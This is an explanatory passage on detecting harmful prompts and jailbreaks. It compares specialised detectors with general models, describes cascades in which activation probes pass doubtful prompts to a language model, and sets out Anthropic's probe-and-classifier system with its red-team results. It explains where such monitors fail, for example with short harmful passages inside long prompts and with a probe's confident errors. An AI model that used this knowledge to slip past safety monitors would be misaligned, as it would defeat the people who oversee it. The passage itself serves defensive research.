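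*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a larger successor benchmark, compared 33 systems from 17 developers, including much newer general models, and found a less one-sided result. In content moderation, the best specialised detectors caught as many harmful prompts and answers as the best general models (93–96%), and the typical specialised detector was about five times as fast. On three of four jailbreak datasets, general models had the higher median detection rate, with fewer false alarms, but the closed frontier models cost ten to a hundred times as much. Two dedicated detectors did best on prompt injection.

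General ability therefore seems to help most with disguised requests, which fits with Flash beating the probes on narrative rewrites. Neither benchmark ranks activation probes, and a probe on a capable model can use that model's processing of the prompt. Waibl and colleagues include standard adversarial suffixes among their 13 jailbreak techniques, but they didn't optimise new ones against each target model, so detection rates for newly optimised suffixes could differ.

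### Passing uncertain prompts to a language model

A cascade uses a probe to decide most prompts and a language model to decide the doubtful ones, whose probe scores fall between two thresholds. The system passes a prompt if its score is at or below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is at or above the upper one.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of their window probe and Flash could have lower overall error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The best version sent about 8% of prompts to Flash. The cascade can outperform Flash because the two detectors make different mistakes, and the probe's are more common near its threshold. The evidence for better accuracy is weaker than that for lower cost, because most of the confidence intervals overlap. The researchers also swept the thresholds on the test data, which can make the best cascade look better than it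 would on new prompts.

A cascade can't correct a probe's confident errors, because it doesn't send those prompts to the language model. In the earlier example, averaging gave a long prompt with a harmful passage a score of −0.9997 and a harmless one a score of −1. Lowering the threshold enough to send the first prompt to the language model would also send a great many harmless ones. A cascade can therefore help with long inputs only if the probe combines token scores in a better way or is trained on long prompts.

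### Probes in production

Google has deployed probes in Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues say that their findings informed this, but they don't report error rates from production. Anthropic has published some. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham and colleagues describe a system in which a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout a conversation and sends suspicious exchanges to a classifier fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for these exchanges is

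0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The system's 0.05% flag rate comes from running it in the background on real traffic throughout December 2025. Nearly all of that traffic was presumably harmless, so the false-positive rate can't have been much higher than the flag rate. This is important evidence because so many thresholds set on curated prompts have failed on real ones. But the low rate is for the whole cascade, in which the probe sent about 5.5% of queries to the classifier.

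The cascade's main advantage over Anthropic's previous systems was that it needed less computing power, about a fortieth of what a single classifier reading every exchange used. Its flag rate was slightly higher than that classifier's 0.038%.

The probe is also designed to handle short harmful passages. In training, Cunningham and colleagues average its scores over 16 consecutive tokens, much like the windows in the Gemini study, and give more weight to the parts of an exchange where the score is highest. Each exchange has only one label, so without the weighting, training would push the probe to treat the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as partly harmful. On recorded jailbreaks, the probe did best with both averaging and weighting, and worst with neither.

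Those recordings contained about 7,000 exchanges about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, written by testers whose attempts were not in the training data. A probe that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of attacks when its threshold was set for 0.1% refusals on WildChat. It nearly matched the Haiku classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Leaving out testers is a weaker test than leaving out attack methods, because different people may use the same methods.

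The errors of the probe and the classifier were also more independent of each other than those of two fine-tuned classifiers, and averaging the probe's and classifier's scores worked better than using either alone. This supports combining a probe with another kind of detector even when compute is not a constraint. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each average using the test data, but equal weights did almost as well, so that choice probably made little difference.

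Traffic figures don't show how many attacks the production system missed, because nobody knows how many there were. Cunningham and colleagues instead paid people to attack it. In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, testers found one serious weakness, an attack that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. Testers had found 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older system. The rate fell from about 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the newer rate is based on a single success, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time if the two systems were equally robust.
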